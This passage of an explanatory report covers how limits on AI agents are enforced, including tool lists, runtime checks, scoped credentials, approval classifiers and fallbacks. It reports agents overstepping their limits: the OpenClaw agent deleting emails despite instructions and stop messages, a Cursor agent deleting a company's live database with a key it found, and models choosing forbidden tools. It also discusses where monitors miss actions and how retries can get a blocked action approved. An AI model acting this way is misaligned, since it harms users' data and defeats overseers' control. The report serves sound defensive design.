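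Krasnovsky compared monitors on eight short recorded runs in which the components and limits changed. A monitor that kept its original definitions could assess compliance in 129 of 362 cases and was wrong in 48. A monitor with updated definitions could assess compliance in 304 cases and was wrong in none. A simpler monitor with updated definitions did equally well, so the improvement came from updating the definitions rather than from the more elaborate geometry.

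The faults in these runs were scripted, engineers had labelled the software changes in advance, and the limits were administrative rules with no established link to service failures. Krasnovsky leaves open whether engineers who see such measurements would prevent more violations. The monitor would detect an update that halved the number of tickets the refund shop's counter covered, but it does not measure whether the customers are satisfied.

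## Enforcing limits on software agents: sandboxes, permissions and runtime checks

A limit has no effect until some part of the system enforces it. For a software agent, enforcement can happen at several points between the model's decision and the result, and some of these are much more reliable than others.

Suppose a customer writes to the online shop that her $140 kettle arrived broken. She adds that she is one of the shop's regional managers, so the $100 refund cap doesn't apply to her. The agent handles the ticket in these steps:

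1. The shop's software sends the model a prompt, which contains the shop's instructions, the ticket and a list of tools.
2. The model responds with a tool call, which is a structured request such as "refund, order 5512, $140". No money has moved yet.
3. The runtime, an ordinary program that connects the model to its tools, receives the call and can check it against rules.
4. If the call passes, the runtime sends it to the payment service with a credential, a secret key that identifies the sender and determines what it may do.
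5. The payment service makes the refund. If the call is a command on the shop's own computer, such as deleting a file, the operating system carries it out inside whatever sandbox the shop has set up.

The shop can set limits at each stage.

| Where the limit acts | Example | What it can guarantee | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Never refund more than $100" | Nothing, though it makes violations rarer | Any case in which the model ignores or loses the instruction |
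| Tool list | The agent has a refund tool but no tool for closing accounts | The agent can't use a missing tool, if the runtime also rejects calls to unlisted tools | Misuse of the listed tools |
| Check before execution | The runtime rejects refunds above $100 | No call that breaks the rule passes the check | Facts outside the call and the records, and other routes to the same effect |
| Credential | The key can issue refunds but not change bank details | The service refuses whatever the key doesn't cover | The reason for a permitted request |
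| Isolation | The agent can reach only the ticket folder and the payment service | Other files and addresses stay out of reach while the isolation holds | What the agent does with the things it can reach |

The prompt works only if the model follows it. Ordinary software enforces the other limits, so the customer can't get past them by claiming to be a manager.

### Forbidding a tool and removing it

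*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compares telling a model not to use certain tools with removing those tools from its list. Each of the 200 tasks gave the model a reason to use a tool outside its role. In one, an analytics agent received a message from someone claiming to be the chief financial officer and asking for an urgent $5,000 refund. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

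| Model | All tools listed, no guidance | All tools listed, prompt names the allowed ones and forbids the rest | Only allowed tools listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since a model can't choose a tool that isn't on its list. Uppala's software also checks each call, in case the model names a tool it was never offered. With explicit instructions, models chose forbidden tools in 4.0 to 37.0 percent of cases. The paper's abstract implies that the range was 48 to 68 percent despite instructions, but those figures come from the condition without guidance.

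Everyday rates would probably be much lower, because Uppala designed the tasks to tempt the models and required them to call some tool. When a further test let the models decline, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call for 99 percent of the requests that its permitted tools could not fulfil, even with the forbidden tools still on its list. But if 20 of the shop's 2,000 daily tickets were as tempting as these tasks, and the agent broke the rule on 4 percent of them, it would still break it about 24 times a month.

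Removing tools can also affect how well a model handles legitimate requests. Llama succeeded slightly more often with the shorter tool list than with the prompt. But Qwen's success rate fell from 60.7 to 48.6 percent, even though the filter never blocked a permitted call.

The tool list may also change without the shop's knowledge. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside services. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) points out that an agent's software typically accepts everything a service offers, including tools added later, so the shop should approve tools one by one and review any additions.

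### The OpenClaw inbox incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, lost control of an agent that she had restrained only with an instruction. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her Mac mini, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". According to her posts, quoted in Willison (2026), this had worked well on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent started deleting emails. It continued after she sent several messages from her phone, including "STOP OPENCLAW", and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

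Yue blamed compaction, saying her instruction was lost in the process. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the agent's software condenses the older parts.

Her explanation is plausible but unproven. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed something. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the agent told her afterwards that it remembered her rule and had violated it. This is weak evidence against her explanation, because a model can produce a plausible account of its past whether or not the rule was in its context at the time. Accounts also differ on the outcome. Yue wrote that the agent was deleting her inbox, while AI Incident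 Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that it "attempted" to delete emails.

Whatever the cause, both the rule and the stop messages were text for the model to interpret. VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass* attributes the failure to an instruction that existed only in the conversation, not in a saved file. Saving it might have protected it from compaction, but the model could still have failed to follow it. A shorter tool list might not have helped either, because the agent worked by running shell commands, which can do almost anything. A credential that allowed the agent to read and label mail but not delete it would have blocked deletions regardless of what remained in the model's context.

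### Checks before execution

A runtime check is deterministic if the same call and the same records always produce the same answer. Some products instead have a second AI model judge each call, which the next section covers.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested deterministic checks on a simulated airline's customer-service agent. The airline's tools carried out any properly formed request, even one that company policy prohibited. For example, the cancellation tool would cancel a non-refundable booking. In 78 percent of the agent's failures, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error.

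The researchers added four checks that read the database before the agent could change it. One tested each proposed cancellation against the fare, timing, insurance and whether the passenger had already flown part of the trip. If a check rejected a call, the agent received the reason and could try something else.

With GPT-4o mini, an old and inexpensive model, the checks raised the share of successful runs from 29.6 to 42.0 percent. A larger repeat of the test on the same tasks gave almost the same improvement, from 30.8 to 43.1 percent. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, but the researchers did not repeat the test with that model.

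The checks improved performance in this test, although safety checks usually reduce it somewhat. A prohibited change to the database also made the task fail, and without the checks the agent had no sign that anything was wrong. The checks blocked the change and let the agent try again. In one task, a customer gave false information to obtain a cancellation. The agent handled this correctly in all 16 runs with the checks and in at most one of 16 without them.

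The checks varied greatly in accuracy. The cancellation check was right all 161 times it blocked a call, and it accounted for most of the improvement. A check on baggage changes was right in only 2 of 42 blocks. Both checks were deterministic, so the baggage check repeated its mistakes consistently. In a simulated shop whose tools already enforced most of the rules, extra checks brought no improvement. A company that controls its own tools should therefore build the rules into them.

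These checks were also "fail-open", meaning if a check crashed, the call went ahead. That is reasonable in an experiment that measures task success, but a payment system should reject the call.

Checking each call separately can miss a violation that builds up over several steps. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, built a shield for an agent that helps plan medical evacuations in a simulation. Its rules govern, among other things, where patient records may go and which approvals must come first. The shield tries each proposed action on a copy of the simulated world and allows the real action only if the copy still complies with the rules. For example, it stops the agent from opening a data channel that would put a patient's record within reach of an unauthorised organisation, even though no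 record has moved yet. A simpler check with no memory of earlier calls missed six of nine attacks and blocked three of nine legitimate sequences.

The researchers then used a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, as the planner and planted a malicious instruction in its input. The planner reached the prohibited state in 6 of 12 episodes without the shield and in none with it. Twelve episodes are too few to establish a precise rate, and larger models might behave differently. Even without a malicious instruction, the shield refused an average of 4.6 calls per episode, although the planner could then try other actions.

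To measure how much the shield hinders the task, Kekatos and colleagues ran 400 episodes with a scripted planner that looked for the fastest evacuation and had no information about the rules on releasing records. The shield reduced the share of episodes with a violation from 77 percent to zero, but it also reduced the share in which the patient's record was delivered from 100 to 85 percent. In all 60 episodes without a delivery, the planner could not reach any permitted destination, so blocking the release was correct.

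The planner recovered in about four-fifths of the episodes that involved a refusal, and the shield typically added two tool calls. But the planner's script included sensible responses to each kind of refusal, and a language model may do worse. In one of the airline tasks, the agent kept running into the same check and failed all five runs.

A rule also has to cover every way the agent could cause the effect it prohibits. Kekatos and colleagues found that three of their tools could put a patient's record in a prohibited place without going through the relevant check. The agent could also grant itself an approval the rules required. They extended the check to all the tools and made the shield ignore approvals the agent had issued. The refund shop needs similar precautions, because a check on the refund tool doesn't cover store credit.

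### What an agent can reach and what it may do

Sandboxes and credentials restrict what an agent can reach, but the user cares about what the agent does with it. In the folder-tidying test, for example, coding agents deleted the password file from the folder they had been asked to tidy. Any sandbox that let them tidy the folder would also have let them delete the file. In AuthorizationBench, too, agents overstepped by taking actions that were technically possible but that the user had not authorised.

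*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and found that none of those on access control addressed well-meant but unrequested actions. Isolation can also fail, so it should not be an agent's only restraint.

Designers can narrow the gap by adding a limit for each task. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that allows an operation only if it falls within both the agent's general permissions and a ceiling for the current task. The refund agent's key might cover every order in the shop, while the ceiling for the kettle ticket permits only one refund of up to $100 on order 5512. The agent then could not refund a different order, either by mistake or because a customer suggested it.

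The system also tracks where information may go, since an agent allowed to read a customer's address may not be allowed to send it to a courier. However, it cannot stop a trusted recipient from passing the address on.

### The PocketOS database

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage their bookings. PocketOS's founder described the incident the next day, while the data were still missing (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

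According to Crane, the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for a key and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web domains, but it could also delete volumes. A single request removed the live data, and the backups appeared to be gone too. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began reconstructing the rest from payment records, calendars and emails.

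Railway later recovered the data. Crane announced the recovery that Sunday, and Railway's chief executive said it took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

Crane wrote that Railway's keys could not be restricted. Railway disputes this. In the company's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that narrower keys existed but this one had access to the whole account, and concedes that the process for creating keys did not make the choice obvious.

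Both may be partly right. Railway offered keys for an account, a workspace or a project, and could limit a project key to one environment, such as testing. These options restrict where a key works. Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for outside apps that connect on a user's behalf. A key for the live project might therefore have been able to delete the project's data even if PocketOS needed the key only for domains.

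Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the same deletion through its API took effect immediately. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained this difference to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

In what Crane called its confession, the agent quoted one of its written rules, which prohibited destructive git commands unless the user requested them. Git is a program for tracking changes to code. The agent had deleted the volume with a web request, so a literal check for git commands would have missed the deletion. The confession is not reliable evidence of why the agent acted as it did, for the same reason that the OpenClaw agent's reply is not.

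Several technical limits could have prevented the loss without relying on the agent's judgement. A sandbox without network access, which is the default in Codex, would have stopped the request. A key that covered only domains would have made the request fail, and a delay would have made it easy to undo.

### The case for fixed limits and their costs

The best argument for fixed technical limits is that their owners can predict how they will behave. An auditor can read the rule that blocks refunds above $100, run last year's calls through it and get the same results every time. When the rule blocks a call, the log can record exactly why. The rule also stays the same when the shop replaces its model. As Kekatos and colleagues point out, organisations that buy models from vendors often can't retrain them, but they can control the connection between the agent and its tools.

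Fixed limits are also quick to enforce. The medical shield took about 5 microseconds per event and Uppala's tool filter took about 1.5 milliseconds, while a language model usually takes far longer to respond.

The most visible cost is blocked work. The airline's baggage check stopped 40 legitimate changes in order to catch two bad ones.

Rules also need upkeep, because every new tool may open another route to a prohibited effect and every change in policy requires a change in the checks. Researchers pay little attention to mistakes in writing rules. Rashidi notes that every enforcement method in the survey assumes the written policy is sound. One of the surveyed studies tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and found that between 69.0 and 98.6 percent were vulnerable, depending on the type of bypass.

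The most basic weakness is that rules check the form of an action, not its purpose. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, studied agents that handle trade documents containing confidential fields. The contents of these fields reached the model in all 105 cases when only the prompt stated the duty to protect them, and in none when software enforced that duty on each tool call. But the software let confidential values through in all seven cases where they appeared outside the named fields. A rule that hides the "bank account" field, for instance, will not hide an account number a clerk typed under "notes".

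Fixed checks therefore work best when the call and the company's records contain everything needed for a decision. The $100 cap and the airline's cancellation policy meet this condition, but "Refund only honest customers" does not, because the call and the records don't show whether a customer is honest.

### Design rules

Since no check will catch every mistake, designers should also limit how much damage a mistake can do.

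Each credential should cover only the operations, records and time that the task requires. The refund agent's key should work only for refunds of up to $100, and the payment service should enforce that cap so that it still applies if the agent gets around the runtime. The shop should also keep other keys out of files that the agent can read. PocketOS gave its agent a task in a test environment, but the agent's real permissions included every key it could find. Short-lived keys reduce this risk. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a system that withdraws a permission as soon as the agent finishes the part of the task that required it.

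Backups should be stored where none of the agent's credentials can delete them. Crane complained that Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, so deleting the volume also deleted its backups. Railway's separate "disaster backups" were off site. The refund shop could copy its order and payment records every night to an account its agent has no key for. It should also practise restoring them, because a backup that is three months old or takes a week to restore may be of little use to a business that needs its bookings the next morning.

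Test and production systems should have separate accounts and credentials. The PocketOS agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed its deletion would affect only the test environment. If its keys had worked only there, a wrong guess could not have harmed the live data. The test system should still resemble the real one in size and complexity. Yue's test inbox was separate from her real one, but by her account it was too small to trigger compaction, so it gave her false confidence.

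Actions should be reversible by default, however the agent carries them out. A deleted record can stay recoverable for a few days, and a change to many records can wait as a draft until someone reviews it. The agent must not be able to shorten the recovery period or empty the trash. The period also has to be long enough for someone to notice a mistake, so 48 hours may be too short if an agent deletes something on a Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday. Storing deleted data costs money, and privacy rules may require the shop to erase some of it sooner. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, but the shop can delay them, for example by holding each message for ten minutes before it goes out.

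## Human approval and fallback when a limit is reached

The owner of the broken $140 kettle wants her money back, but the refund agent may pay only $100. Blocking the larger payment is easier than deciding what to do with her request afterwards. If the agent tells her it can do nothing, the shop fails a customer with a fair claim. If a busy employee approves every request above $100 without reading it, the cap no longer protects the shop.

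A system can respond in five main ways when it reaches a limit:

| Response | In the refund shop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse and continue | The payment service rejects $140, and the agent offers a new kettle instead | The agent may find another route to the forbidden result |
| Ask a person | An employee reads the claim and decides | People are slow and may approve without checking |
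| Ask an automated reviewer | A second AI model compares the claim with the order and the shop's policy | It may misjudge the same cases as the agent |
| Switch to a simpler controller | A fixed script records the claim and tells the customer that staff will reply | It does less of the work, and the switch may come too late |
| Stop | The shop turns the agent off | Half-finished tasks stay half finished |

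Designers can combine human approval with fallback. In the "auto mode" of Anthropic's Claude Code, an automated reviewer checks risky actions. When it blocks one, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand. If no user is available, the program ends instead.

### Testing people and a classifier on the same commands

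People are poor at reviewing a long series of commands, even though asking a person seems the safest of the five responses. The evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

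The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The classifier, the AI model that reviews actions in auto mode, blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only six commands that the classifier had allowed.

These figures also show that a second check can add little. The classifier missed 116 commands, and testers caught about 5 percent of those, well below their overall rate. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

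Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue can't fully explain this, since even fresh testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands. Even a professional may not be able to tell what a line of code in a prompt will do.

Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers worked in a special test environment, so they had less to lose than they would on their own projects. The comparison counts only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100 percent, and the article gives no false-alarm rate for this test. These are good reasons to doubt that the 13.6 percent figure applies to careful people working on their own projects, but weaker reasons to doubt that the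 classifier did better than people who were clicking through prompts, because the gap is so large.

Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4 percent. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

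### When to ask

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents before starting work. The difference suggests that people engage more when asked about the agent's plan than about its next command, though neither figure measures how well they detect danger. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, and a user may reject a safe plan because it solves the wrong problem.

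A plan also reaches the user at a better time, just after they have described the task, when changing direction is still easy. By the fortieth command, the user may be thinking about something else, and a refusal interrupts work that is nearly finished.

Approving a plan is not enough, because a plan rarely lists every command and the agent may depart from it. A user who approves a plan to "remove unused files" may not realise that this includes the only copy of a password file. The approval should therefore set narrower limits for the task that software can enforce. Anything outside those limits, such as deleting a file that has no backup, should require new approval.

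In AuthorizationBench, agents that consulted the user overstepped less often. But an agent may ask too late, so the software should decide when to ask.

### An automated reviewer in two stages

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the classifier works and gives results from March 2026. Some actions never reach it. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project folder without review, because users can undo such edits with the project's version history. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go through two stages:

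1. A fast check answers only "block" or "allow". Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
2. If the fast check says "block", the same model examines the action again, this time reasoning step by step. Its answer is final.

The company tested this design on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside.

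| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. If the refund shop's 2,000 daily actions produced false alarms at the same rates, the fast check alone would block about 170 legitimate actions a day, and both stages together would block about eight. The shop might accept the extra missed actions for replies to customers but not for large payments. For those payments, it could skip the second stage and send whatever the fast check blocks to a person.

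The 17 percent is a rough estimate because it comes from only 52 cases, about nine of them misses. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The cases are still valuable because they really happened. They are also harder than the planted commands in the August study, which were clearly dangerous.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent then overwrites the code's shared history. The classifier treats the request as permission, even though the user agreed only to the goal and not to that method. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to correct this, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

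The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This prevents the agent's explanations, or instructions an attacker hides in a web page, from influencing the classifier's decision. Leaving out this text also removes useful evidence. If the agent cancels "job 123" and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the number or made it up.

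Letting an agent continue after a refusal gives it more chances to get a dangerous action approved. Suppose it keeps trying variations, and each has an independent 17 percent chance of approval. The chance that at least one is approved is 43 percent after three attempts and 98 percent after twenty. Handing over to a person after three consecutive refusals is therefore an important part of the design. In practice, an agent given a clear reason for a refusal may stop trying, but one that keeps pursuing the task may try something the reviewer is worse at judging.

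Later tests were more favourable, but they measured different things. The safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with artificial cases, and its miss rate on them fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time even without auto mode, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. The automatic reviewer in OpenAI's Codex had a clearer effect in the same test. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 percent of the time with full access and 5.83 percent of the time with the reviewer on. OpenAI released a new version of that reviewer shortly afterwards.

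### Switching to a trusted backup

A car about to hit a wall has no time to ask a person, and perhaps not even a second AI model, so it needs a backup that can take over at once. Engineers call this runtime assurance. A common form is the Simplex architecture, which has four parts: an untrusted controller that does the work well but that nobody has proved safe, a monitor that checks the system's state and the controller's proposed action, a switch that can transfer control, and a trusted backup simple enough for engineers to verify. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) extends this design to groups of robots.

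Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain that the main advantage of run time assurance is that the safety proof does not depend on how the main, untrusted controller works. Engineers can replace a neural network with a newer one without repeating the proof. They still need some confidence in the main controller, because a system that constantly switches to its backup will get little done.

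The untrusted controller can also be human. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

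A backup works only if the system switches to it while still in a recoverable state, meaning one from which that particular backup can keep the system safe from then on. The recoverable states form an invariant set, as described earlier for the braking car.

The monitor also has to allow for what might happen before its next check. Mehmood and colleagues calculate how far the system could move towards danger in that time if the untrusted controller did the worst thing possible, and have the monitor switch controllers if less room than that remains. The braking car, for example, needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. Suppose its untrusted controller can accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared. In a tenth of a second, the car could get 2 metres closer to the wall and add 1.2 metres to its stopping distance. So a monitor that checks ten times a second must switch about 43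 metres from the wall, and one that checks once a second must switch at about 74 metres.

Returning control too soon could make the system switch back and forth between the main controller and the backup. Mehmood and colleagues return control only if the system could survive several intervals of the worst behaviour. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) keeps the backup in control for a minimum time so that the system has settled before the main controller resumes.

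Finding the recoverable states is usually the hard part. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that engineers often approximate them with a fixed, simple shape. This makes the check fast, but the shape may leave out many states that the backup could handle, so the system switches to the backup more often than necessary.

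The refund shop could use a backup script that pays nothing, promises nothing and queues each ticket for staff. The script is easy to verify because it has no access to money, but it can't keep promises the agent has already made, so the switch must happen before the agent promises more parcels than the warehouse can pack. The script is also safe only for a while. If staff can answer 300 tickets a day and 2,000 arrive, 1,700 customers will still be waiting after one day.

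A partial restriction may work better than a complete switch. Bensalem and colleagues propose giving an agent less autonomy and fewer permitted actions as conditions worsen, and having a human take over or the agent stop safely if that is not enough. When fraud rises, the shop could let the agent keep answering questions about deliveries while staff handle all refunds.

### The Cruise collision

In automated driving, a fallback usually ends in a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state meant to reduce the risk of a crash when the vehicle can't or shouldn't continue its trip. The vehicle might stop in its lane or pull over first. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that, despite its name, the condition need not have the lowest possible risk, and that the standard defining it does not claim to cover safety.

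Koopman was writing about a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 that involved a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The most detailed account is by the engineering firm Exponent, in an analysis that Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with a state regulator. A human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which had no one inside. The car braked but hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. Its fallback then made her injuries worse:

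1. The software had to work out where the impact had occurred. The lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, had just lost sight of most of the pedestrian, apart from a raised leg. The software wrongly concluded that she had been at the side of the car.
2. For a frontal collision, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. For a side collision, its instructions were to pull over into the outermost lane.
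3. The car was already in that lane, but an error in its map led the software to reject the position.
4. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car moved off again. It dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour.
5. One wheel began to turn differently from the others because of her body. The software treated this as a malfunction and brought the car to a final stop, 8.8 seconds after the impact.

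According to Koopman, remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. If the wheel had not malfunctioned, the car might have dragged her as far as 100 feet.

Exponent found no broken sensor or software fault that could have contributed. The fallback worked as designed, but the software had misread the situation. One of the car's cameras showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, yet the software did not identify them as belonging to a person. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and investigated before driving on. Cruise paid for this analysis and published it with parts removed, so Koopman advises readers to assume it shows the company in the best possible light. Its criticism of the car's behaviour is therefore more credible.

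Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The new version would have kept the car stationary in the same situation.

Pulling over is sensible after a minor scrape, because a stopped car can block traffic or cause another crash. Koopman suspects that public criticism of stranded robotaxis encouraged Cruise to have its cars move quickly. But pulling over is itself an action and needs its own limits. After a collision with something that might be a person, Koopman would keep the car still until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath. He also recommends waiting briefly for remote staff. There may be exceptions, such as a car stopped on a railway crossing, which remote staff would need a way to move.

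The choice of fallback also depended on the sensors that had just lost track of the pedestrian. When a system falls back because its information may be wrong, it should base its next action on separate evidence where possible. If there is none, it should choose an action that does little damage even if its information is wrong.

### Air France 447 and sudden handovers

Handing control to a person also fails if that person isn't ready. The French air accident investigators' *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012) describes such a handover on a night flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Ice crystals probably blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, and the handover surprised the two copilots. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the copilot flying the plane raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds.

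The aircraft left its flight envelope in less than a minute. It stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift, and a warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

Neither copilot had practised manual flying or the procedure for unreliable airspeed at high altitude. BEA also criticised the safety planning for assuming that a surprised crew would first keep the aircraft under control and then quickly identify the problem. The autopilot handed control to the crew when the instruments were least reliable, and they had to work out what was wrong while flying the aircraft. An employee who suddenly has to take over 200 half-finished refund tickets faces a similar but much less dangerous problem.

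### Rules for designing approvals and fallbacks

Designers should reserve approval requests for decisions with serious consequences. If the refund agent asks for approval on 60 tickets a day and an employee needs four minutes for each, the reviews take four hours. If the shop required approval for all 200 daily refunds in the same four hours, the employee would have 72 seconds for each. Technical limits should settle the clear cases, so that people see only those that need judgement. Each request should state what will change, whether anyone can undo it, and why the agent needs permission. "Send $140 to a bank account added this morning" is more useful to a reviewer than a payment command and an order number.

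For a handover to be safe, the system must also be able to stay out of danger while the person notices the request, understands the situation and acts. If a car may leave its recoverable states in two seconds and a remote operator needs ten seconds to respond, the operator cannot prevent that danger. The car needs an automatic backup, and the operator can help once the car has stopped. The refund agent allows more time for a decision, because a payment can usually wait until morning. It should reserve the money and tell the customer when to expect a decision.

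If nobody answers a request for approval, the system needs a safe default. For a payment or a deletion, this is normally to do nothing, and silence must never count as consent. But doing nothing may be dangerous for a system in motion. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its default has to keep it flying steadily while the crew finds the fault. For a task with several steps, the designer should choose a default for each step. For example, the agent can wait if the shop hasn't yet cancelled a customer's order, but after the cancellation it may be safer to complete a refund that staff have already approved.

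The shop should test its reviewers with planted cases, as Anthropic did. It could add two fake requests a day to the approval queue, such as a refund to an account that doesn't match the order, and make sure that no money moves if someone approves them. After a month it would have 60 results. If reviewers caught 80 percent, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points. Real fraud may be too rare to keep staff alert, so they should know that the tests exist and learn afterwards which ones they missed. The same cases can be used to test an automated reviewer whenever the shop changes its model. The shop should also include legitimate requests that look suspicious, or it may end up rewarding reviewers who reject everything.

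Fallbacks need rehearsal because ordinary operation seldom exercises them. Cruise had driven more than five million miles before the San Francisco collision, so engineers have to create such rare events in simulation. The simulations should include faults in the fallback's own information, such as a wrong map or a person the sensors have lost. Staff need practice too. Cruise had a written plan for serious incidents, but one employee told investigators that colleagues abandoned it that night because it required too much manual work. The refund shop could switch to its backup script for an hour every month, without warning the staff on duty, and measure how long they take to find the unfinished refunds and complete them correctly.

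## Revising limits while the agent is in use

After six months, the refund shop's staff are approving almost all of the about 20 claims a day between $100 and $150. A manager proposes raising the agent's cap to $150, which would save customers a wait and staff more than an hour a day. The high approval rate is weak evidence for the change. Staff may be approving without looking, as most testers in Anthropic's study did, and the agent has never paid a claim of this size on its own.

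### The case for fixed limits and the case for adjustable ones

A fixed limit is easy to audit. If a customer disputes a decision from March, the shop knows which limit applied. If software adjusts the limit every day, the shop has to reconstruct what it was when the decision was made. Pressure is also less likely to change a fixed limit, because managers don't reopen the argument at the end of every bad quarter. And a thief can't raise it by making small, honest claims for months before making a large false one.

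The conditions around a fixed limit change. Marín and Chaudhary point out that fixed rules give strong guarantees about each request but can't detect drift in an agent's overall behaviour. Attackers can also study an agent's responses and stay just inside its limits. The effect of a limit may change even when its number stays the same. If a kettle's price rises from $95 to $105 over three years and crosses the limit, its buyers have to wait for staff, although nobody at the shop decided that they should.

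Adjustable limits can respond to such changes. When fraud rises from 2 to 8 percent of claims, the shop wants stricter rules within days, and methods such as adaptive conformal inference can tighten a threshold before anyone has identified the cause. These methods also loosen the threshold when recorded errors become rarer, even if the only reason is that thieves go undetected or the agent has discouraged customers from complaining. People loosen limits for poor reasons too, often because the limits are inconvenient.

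Fixed limits make the most sense for actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, and adjustable limits for frequent decisions whose results can be checked. Claude Code's auto mode uses both kinds. Its classifier evaluates most of the risky actions case by case, but Anthropic designed it never to approve certain actions, such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside service. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally to do one of these.

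### Tightening automatically and loosening on evidence

Under a common compromise, software can tighten a limit immediately, but loosening it requires evidence and a decision by someone other than the agent. As with default deny, the reasoning is that a mistaken restriction usually causes only a delay.

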